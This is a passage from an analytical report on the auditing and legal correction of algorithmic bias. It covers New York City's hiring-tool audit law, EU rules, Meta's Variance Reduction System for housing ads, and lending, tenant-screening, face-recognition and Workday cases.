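The audits they did find had mostly good results, with 96% of 386 impact ratios above 0.8. *Applied and Filtered*, the study of Barcelona's employment agency, repeats this as 96% of audits, which is a much stronger claim. The ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, so a report could contain a failing ratio even though nearly all its ratios passed. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

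### Why a high pass rate doesn't show that tools improved

Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, amendments to New York's anti-discrimination law may make an employer liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless the employer can show that the tool is job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone sue. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that ignoring Local Law 144 is less risky than complying with it.

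Selective publication can produce a high pass rate from mediocre tools. Suppose 400 employers use covered tools, and half of the tools pass on every ratio. If 18 employers with good results and two with bad results publish their audits, then 5% of employers have published an audit and 90% of the published audits pass. If the two with bad results later take their audits down, the pass rate rises to 100% even though no one has changed a tool.

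Employers can't be withholding every audit with a failing ratio, because about half of the published audits include one. Some employers may see no risk in a low ratio for a small group, or may have concluded that publishing is safe because the law doesn't punish a bad result. But nobody outside these companies knows what the unpublished audits contain.

Following the same tool from year to year would avoid part of this problem. Gerchick and colleagues tried this, but found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first audit, so they couldn't have shown a fix. The reports also lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether the vendor had changed the tool. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, so only people who had saved a copy of the earlier one could still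 read it.

### What the published audits leave out

An audit can comply with the law without using any data from the employer that posts it. Auditors may pool records from several employers and different kinds of jobs, which can hide disparities as pymetrics' pooled results did. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results for HireVue's tools in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. An applicant to one of those companies can't tell from these audits what results the tool produced at that company.

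Auditors can use test data if there isn't enough real data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so any differences between groups come from chance, and the resulting ratios don't measure anything about the tool.

Missing data causes more trouble. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had to leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. If x is the number of unknown applicants, the group's selection rate must lie between two limits:

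selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

A tool that selects 50% of group A and 45 of the 100 known applicants in group B has a selection-rate ratio of 0.90. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all belong to group B. Group B's selection rate could then be anywhere from 30% (45 ÷ 150) if none of them were selected to 63% (95 ÷ 150) if all were, and the ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27.

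Where audits gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this test. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That still makes a published pass uncertain, though an employer could reduce the uncertainty by persuading more applicants to answer the demographic questions.

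### Two years of weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

The number is low partly because complaints often didn't reach the department. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain, because an employer that hides its audit may also fail to tell them about the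 tool.

The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, over issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results. None was for a low impact ratio, because the law doesn't prohibit one.

Those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither review could find employers that hadn't. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is nearly $550,000 a year, but it won't deter an employer that expects never to be checked.

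The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline and get technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the Comptroller's findings is similar.

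### What the city has done since

The department has become more aggressive in 2026, though mostly about consumer prices and subscriptions. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm counts algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

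In May 2026, New York City Council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. Separately, the Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how algorithmic tools affect employees.

These steps could get more employers to publish audits and make the audits better, but they don't change what an employer has to do about a bad result. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still lists the same three duties: get an audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

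### Could the law work out of sight?

Defenders of the law can argue that its main effects wouldn't appear in published audits. A vendor that knows its customers will need an audit may test its tool and fix any bias beforehand. An employer that fears a bad result may decide not to buy the tool. In both cases the law would have worked, but the public would see only a good audit or no audit.

Some evidence suggests that laws requiring bias audits lead to fixes. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Nine of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients, although Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. Clients who care about meeting the rule's 0.8 threshold might change a tool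 to do so. Auditors also have reason to sell advice on improving tools, since the official audit doesn't include any.

Dropping a tool doesn't necessarily remove bias, however, because the recruiters who replace it may select people less fairly, and nobody has to audit them. An employer can also avoid the law by keeping the tool and telling recruiters to give it slightly less weight, which changes little for applicants. An auditor's client who wants an impact ratio of 0.8 can get it by choosing more favourable data.

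To find out whether the law deters bad tools, researchers would need records that the city doesn't collect:

- A register of the tools employers use, including those they have stopped using and why.
- Every completed audit, published or not, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data.
- Vendors' records of what they changed before and after each audit.
- Selection rates by group and job for several years on either side of July 2023, from New York and from places without such a law.

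Data on similar jobs outside New York would allow a comparison. If the average impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in New York and from 0.75 to 0.82 elsewhere, the law might account for the extra 0.03. But vendors often sell the same version everywhere, so a fix made for New York could raise the ratio in both places and make the law look ineffective. Researchers could address this by comparing vendors that have many New York customers with vendors that have few.

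Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in one public place, and that each audit identify the tool's version. These changes would make it easier to see when a tool has been repaired. They would also make it easier to spot employers withholding audits, if the agency knew which employers were using a covered tool.

### Laws that require a response

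Other laws connect testing and repair in different ways.

| Law | Independent audit | What a company must do about bias |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Every year | Publish the result |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | None | Avoid using AI that has a discriminatory effect |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | None | Notify people about the tool; courts may consider anti-bias testing |
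| EU AI Act, high-risk systems from December 2027 | Not for most hiring tools | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules |
| EU Digital Services Act | Every year, for the largest platforms | Adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why not |

Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach to New York. Its law makes the discriminatory effect itself a civil rights violation, so an employer that finds bias in a tool has a legal reason to fix it. But the law doesn't require employers to check for bias, so the bias may stay hidden unless somebody sues. Connecticut's law gives employers some encouragement to check. Cunningham and Witt report that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

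The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the vendor. It classes AI systems for hiring as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their vendors to examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. Under Article 72, the vendor must keep collecting information on how the system performs after release. If the vendor has reason to think the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct it immediately or take it out of use, and to tell the deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use and alert the vendor if they find a serious risk.

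This covers several steps that New York's law leaves out. It requires the company that can repair the system to do so, and it requires the deployer to pass on what it sees. Barcelona Activa, which couldn't find out how its recruitment platform ranked candidates, would have been in a stronger position if its vendor had been required to monitor the results.

But the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a vendor can dispute whether a given disparity violates the requirements. Vendors of hiring tools also mostly assess their own compliance. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, according to *Applied and Filtered*, so no one will be able to measure their effect for some time.

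The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check compliance with the whole Act, including its rules on assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, such as the right not to face discrimination. If their audit opinion isn't fully positive, they recommend specific changes. The platform then has a month to report how it will make those changes, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead.

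A similar rule in New York would require an employer with a ratio of 0.60 to say what it planned to do and when. The employer could still refuse to act, but the next auditor could check whether it had kept any promises it made. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, so the auditors have some incentive to recommend only what the platforms are willing to do.

As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law went further than New York's. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it required deployers to report any they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Lawmakers then delayed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated rewriting it. The 2024 text therefore shows what such a duty could look like, but it may not match what Colorado employers must do today. A separate Colorado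 law on insurers' algorithms took effect in November 2023, but Groves and colleagues note that it doesn't require independent audits.

### When an audit meets the standard but misses the question

A duty to correct systems that break the rules depends on what counts as a violation. The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows the official European standards. If a standard is too weak, a biased system can pass without triggering the duty to fix it.

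Jin and colleagues' study of forensic DNA software shows how that can happen, although the errors it deals with aren't group biases. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if someone else had. The analyst affects this ratio by entering an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

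Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to test it and establish the range of samples for which it works. Performance depends on the number of contributors, the total amount of DNA and how much came from each person. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

The main question for an audit is where the software stops being reliable. The five audits that Jin and colleagues examined could count as compliant without answering it by setting limits on the software's use. The standard was also meant to have auditors test the whole process, including the people involved, but the audits mostly measured the software alone. They avoided describing errors as failures and left out details outsiders would need to check their claims.

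Jin and colleagues trace this to the standard's wording. It tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain issues, which they can do with little or no testing, and it leaves important terms undefined. Judges may then take compliance as a sign of quality. One federal court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

A fairness standard that only required vendors to "consider" bias in their training data would have the same weakness. To avoid it, a standard for hiring tools would have to specify which groups to compare, require results for each type of job at the cut-off the employer uses, and define a failing result. It would also have to specify who must act on a failure and by when.

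## What do regulators and courts make companies change?

Regulators and courts can order a company to make a particular change, sometimes with numerical targets, whereas New York's audit law lets an employer publish a bad result and carry on as before. The best-documented case of a required change is Meta, which agreed in 2022 to change how it chooses who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. Outside tests later found that the new system made audiences more balanced but that the ads reached fewer people. In most other cases, nobody has published a retest.

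### What the first settlement left out

An advertiser on Facebook picks the set of people who may see an ad, which is called targeting. Meta's algorithms then pick which of those people see it, which is called delivery.

The first audits examined ad targeting. In 2016 ProPublica bought an ad aimed at house hunters and hid it from users whom Facebook associated with Black, Hispanic or Asian American people. Facebook approved the ad within minutes. It then promised to block such ads, but ProPublica could still buy them a year later. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued with several partners, and Facebook settled in March 2019.

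That settlement changed the advertiser's side of the system. Facebook removed targeting options that described or were closely related to race, sex and other protected characteristics, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). It also put all active housing ads in a public library, where people could search for ads they hadn't received. It modified Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audiences.

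None of this dealt with delivery, the step in which Facebook chooses which of the targeted users see an ad. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads for different jobs with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, and supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. Its algorithms predicted who would respond to each ad, so an advertiser who wanted to reach everyone could still reach a skewed audience.

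In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether the skew reflects who is qualified for the job, as a company could argue. They compared ads for jobs with the same requirements, such as driving deliveries for Domino's and for Instacart. Domino's has a larger share of male drivers than Instacart, and Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men. LinkedIn's ad delivery showed no such skew, which suggests that the problem was avoidable.

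Researchers also tested Special Ad Audiences and found that the bias persisted in the new tool. Meta dropped the tool in 2022, first for housing ads and then for job and credit ads. Meta called it "an early way to address concerns" in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment and Credit Advertisers* (2022).

### The 2022 settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had filed its own complaint in August 2018, covering targeting and delivery. It charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, the same month as the private settlement. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, so the case passed to the Justice Department. The two sides negotiated until June 2022, when the Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day. The Justice Department pointed out that the 2019 settlement hadn't addressed delivery by machine-learning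 algorithms, according to Claims Journal (2022).

Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for a company of its size. The more demanding terms required Meta to build software to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it, and to agree on numerical targets with the Justice Department. If they couldn't agree, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its lawsuit, so Meta had a reason not to stall.

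The two sides announced the targets in January 2023, almost four years after HUD's charge. Meta calls the software the Variance Reduction System.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever a user opens Facebook, ads compete for the space in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

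total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking.

Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of $4 and a quality score of 0.02, and Meta predicts a 2% chance that a woman will click on it and a 1.5% chance that a man will. The ad is worth 4 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10 in her auction and 4 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.08 in his. If the best rival ad is worth 0.09 in both auctions, she sees the apartment ad and he doesn't, even though the advertiser treated them alike.

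The Variance Reduction System can raise or lower a bid by multiplying it. With a multiplier of 1.25, the ad's value in the man's auction rises to 0.095, so he sees it too. With a multiplier of 0.8, the ad's value in the woman's auction falls to 0.084, so neither of them sees it. Both changes make the audience more equal, but only raising the bid shows the apartment ad to someone who would not otherwise have seen it.

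The software that picks the multiplier uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of how far the ad's audience has drifted to predict whether raising or lowering the bid would reduce the drift. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race.

That drift is what Meta and the Justice Department call variance. It compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times Meta displays the ad:

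variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

To calculate the eligible share, the system weights each person by the number of ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. People who rarely use Facebook therefore have little effect on it, even if they need a home. If half of the eligible people are men but they see 60% of all the ads, the system's target for men is 60% of the housing ad's impressions.

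For race, Meta sorts users into Black, Hispanic, white and other, using estimates from surnames and postcodes with the weaknesses described earlier.

### The targets and the paid reviewer

The targets specify what share of housing ads must keep their variance within 10% or 5%. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results for September to December 2023.

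| Measure and limit on variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met every target, but beat those for race by only 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. The race targets were also fairly loose. The agreement allowed nearly one housing ad in five to reach an audience whose racial makeup differed by more than 10% from that of the users eligible to see it.

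Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. Guidehouse also used invented data to test Meta's methods for sampling users and estimating race. Its questions led Meta to discover that, over about five weeks, more than a quarter of the user samples it draws to measure eligible audiences were smaller than requested. Guidehouse estimated that this fault could have inflated the results by less than the margin by which Meta had passed.

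Imana and colleagues object to the targets themselves because the system counts impressions rather than people. Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the system would count that as a perfect balance between the sexes.

The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many times it is shown. The researchers analyzed about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes audience sizes, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave its largest campaigns uncorrected and still have 81% of ads within the limit. There is no evidence that Meta has done this, but Guidehouse's job was to check the percentage of ads within the limit, and that check alone wouldn't reveal it.

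### What independent tests found

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system, as ordinary advertisers without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions. They tested the six ads separately for race and sex, with three audiences for each test, which made 36 pairs.

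With the system, variance fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 pairs that tested it had a variance below 5% even without the system. That makes Meta's better results for sex in Guidehouse's table less impressive than they look.

The figures depend on an estimate of the eligible shares, which only Meta knows. The researchers used the average audience of the ads that the system had corrected. This is partly circular, because corrected ads will tend to look close to their own average. But the system clearly changed who saw the hair product ad. Facebook gave Black users 60% to 65% of its impressions when it ran normally, and 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as a housing ad.

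Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. When the researchers declared the same hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of the impressions went to Black users, nearly the same as for an ordinary ad. Against the estimated eligible share of 42%, that is a variance of roughly 13% to 18%. The Justice Department's targets apply only to housing, and Meta hasn't published any for jobs or credit. This test used one ad on three audiences, which is too few to establish how the system treats job ads in general. Still, Meta was using what it described as the same system, and the ads came within the limit only for housing, where a court could enforce it.

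### Balanced audiences, but fewer people

Across all 36 pairs, ads with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12.0% more per person reached. The repair therefore reduces the audience an advertiser can reach on a fixed budget.

The researchers broke down the hair ad's audience by group. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad, which is levelling down. In a fifth comparison, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other gained little.

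Those six comparisons leave out the case that matters most for fair housing, an ad that starts out skewed towards white users. The hair ad started out skewed towards Black women, so the system was correcting in the other direction. To correct a housing ad skewed towards white users, the system might raise its bids for Black users and show them homes they would have missed, or it might mostly lower its bids for white users. The published breakdown doesn't show which would happen.

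There are other reasons for caution. The system took a few hours to start working, so a day-long test may understate its effect on a month-long campaign. The two ads in each pair went to different people so that the ads wouldn't bid against each other, but other advertisers may have competed more for one group than the other. All the audiences came from North Carolina's voter records.

The loss of reach is also avoidable. The researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did. Advertisers couldn't do this for housing themselves, because the settlements bar them from targeting by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

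No one has measured whether the system helped anybody find a home. Someone who clicks on an ad may not get a lease, and Meta doesn't know whom the landlord chose.

### When the oversight was due to end

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta would be under court oversight through June 27, 2026. The settlement lasted four years, but the targets applied for only about three and a half because Meta spent the first six months building the system.

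That date has passed, and there is no public sign that anyone extended the oversight. It isn't publicly known whether Meta still runs the system. The Justice Department's web page on the case was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reports from Guidehouse, the last from October 2024. Reports were due every four months, so there should have been about five more.

Meta's rules for advertisers seem to have stayed the same. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' policies, recorded no sentences added to or removed from Meta's help page on housing, job and financial ads between June 28 and August 1, 2026. But those rules concern how advertisers label and target their ads, so Meta could switch off the delivery system without changing them.

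Outsiders could check whether Meta still corrects who sees housing ads by repeating the 2025 tests. The tests need no special access, and 36 pairs of ads at $20 an ad would cost $1,440. If an ad declared as housing now reached the same skewed audience as an ordinary ad, Meta would have stopped or weakened the correction. The government gave up its claims over what Meta did before June 2022, and promised not to sue over the same allegations while the agreement lasted. Now that the agreement has ended, it could sue over later conduct, though it has shown little interest in such cases since 2025.

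### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

No other case has produced as much public testing as Meta's.

| Case | What the company had to do | What outsiders know about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart, monitored 2020–2024 | Let a monitor test its lending model | The monitor found a disparity and a possible fix, and Upstart didn't accept the monitor's test for adopting it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Stop using face recognition for five years and delete photos and models | The chain has since closed |
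| SafeRent, 2024 | Stop scoring tenants with housing vouchers unless an outsider validates the score | No published figures on whether more of them found homes |
| Earnest, 2025 | Drop two rules and test its models regularly | Reports go to the state's attorney general |
| Meta's job ads in Europe, 2025 | Nothing binding | No published retest |
| Workday, sued in 2023 | Nothing so far | Hearing due in March 2027 |

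Upstart runs an online marketplace where banks use its model to decide on personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, submitted loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

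The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. This idea comes from disparate impact law. In a typical US case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice disadvantages a group, and the company then shows a legitimate business reason for it. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would have served the same purpose with less harm.

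Less discriminatory alternatives to a machine-learning model often exist, because many models can be about equally accurate overall while making mistakes about different people. Engineers can train hundreds of versions with different inputs and settings, discard the inaccurate ones, and choose the remaining version with the smallest disparity.

The dispute with Upstart was about how much accuracy a company has to give up. In an invented example, a lender's current model is wrong for 10.0% of borrowers, though the figure ranges from 9.7% to 10.3% depending on which borrowers it is tested on. An alternative is wrong for 10.2% and raises the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 0.78 to 0.85. The monitor argued that a difference within the model's margin of uncertainty shouldn't count as a real loss. Upstart didn't accept that test. For a lender, the best estimate is still that the alternative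 would make 200 more mistakes per 100,000 loans.

I'd expect most courts to find some loss acceptable, but nobody knows how much, because few cases about algorithms have got that far.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the two sides at an impasse. The agreement was voluntary, so the monitor could publish its view but couldn't make Upstart change the model.

The monitor had the stronger case for a single model change, since Upstart couldn't reliably tell the two models apart by accuracy. Upstart's position makes more sense over repeated updates, because a lender that accepted a small loss of accuracy each time could end up with a noticeably worse model, unless the rule required it to compare each new version with the best one available.

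### SafeRent and Earnest

SafeRent sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have covered much of her rent, but a landlord rejected her because of her score. She and another applicant sued in 2022, arguing that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers.

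A federal judge approved a settlement with SafeRent in November 2024. The company denied wrongdoing, paid about $2.3 million, and agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers or recommend accepting or declining them. SafeRent can bring back a score for these applicants only if an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated it as fair.

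Under the settlement, the company has to prove that a new score is fair before landlords can use it, which reverses the usual order of events. But landlords can still look at an applicant's credit history and reject them for the same things that would have lowered their score. To find out whether the settlement helped, someone would have to compare how often landlords accepted voucher holders before and after it.

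Massachusetts intervened further in a company's internal processes in its settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general announced the $2.5 million settlement over Earnest's lending models in July 2025. According to the attorney general, Earnest hadn't tested the models for disparate impact. One model used the loan default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and a rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

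Earnest had to stop using both. It also had to keep an inventory of its algorithms, test them regularly for disparities, look for less discriminatory alternatives and report to the attorney general. The recurring tests probably matter more than the two deletions, because removing one biased input may do little if another input carries the same information. But the public can't see the reports, so it has to trust the attorney general's office to read them and follow up.

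### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of US stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in December 2023 that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that false alerts were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one suspect in over 130 stores across the country. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave.

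The FTC's order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. It also required the company to delete the photos it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell outside firms that had received the photos to do the same.

If a company deleted only the photos, it would keep whatever its models had already learned from them. The FTC had already dealt with this problem in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting models also removes some of the profit from collecting data improperly. But it doesn't correct a bias, and a company can lawfully build a new model with the same bias.

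Deletion is hard to verify from outside because regulators mostly rely on the company's written confirmation. The order also left Rite Aid's software suppliers free to sell face recognition to other shops. It had little time to work, because Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years earlier, and closed its last stores in October 2025.

### European rulings on job ads

The US settlement with Meta didn't protect job seekers in Europe. The campaign group Global Witness bought job ads on Facebook in several European countries without targeting either sex. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and the ads for preschool teachers mostly to women.

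In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. An outside group's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut but didn't. Outside auditors could therefore win such a case without seeing the algorithm. In the autumn of 2025 France's Defender of Rights, a public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion and gave Meta three months to report on what it would do.

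The Dutch and French bodies ruled that Facebook's ads discriminated, but neither can force Meta to change anything. Their findings can support a later lawsuit, but so far there is no published evidence that Facebook has stopped discriminating.

### Workday

The lawsuit against Workday could decide whether people can hold the vendor of a hiring tool responsible, along with the employers who use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its tools.

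In July 2024 the judge dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let the disparate impact claims continue (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). The judge reasoned that employers may have handed part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group, under a lenient standard (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). A June 2026 ruling let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

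The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent rejected applicants as a class. They argue that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

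On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed class and break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on and how to set them up. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday handed over didn't include it.

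Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications fail and rejected people will have similar stories wherever they applied. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age and race at both kinds of employer, allowing for differences between the jobs.

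The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has found Workday's tools biased or ordered a change. If the case can't proceed as a class action, applicants may have to sue one at a time, and few could afford the experts needed to examine the software. If the plaintiffs win, Workday would have a strong reason to look for less discriminatory models, at least for race and sex. The reason would be weaker for age, because federal law lets a company defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a fairer alternative exists.

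### The federal retreat and the states' response

Several of these cases depend on disparate impact, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported Mobley's lawsuit in 2024, citing its guidance on measuring adverse impact from AI, but later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government notes. The EEOC also decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its rules on equal credit, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

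The retreat doesn't change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment discrimination law in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Mobley's case shows, but they lose the help of agencies that can investigate many employers at once and demand records before filing a lawsuit. It was an agency complaint, HUD's against Facebook, that led to the only court-backed targets for an algorithm's delivery of ads. A private group would have found it hard to sustain four years of negotiation and then four years of monitoring.

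Some states are trying to fill the gap. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states told residents and companies in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new duties, but it holds public and private organisations responsible for the fairness of their practices and names data collection as one way to ensure it.

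States have also made rules that bind companies. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which gives future plaintiffs records to examine. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025.

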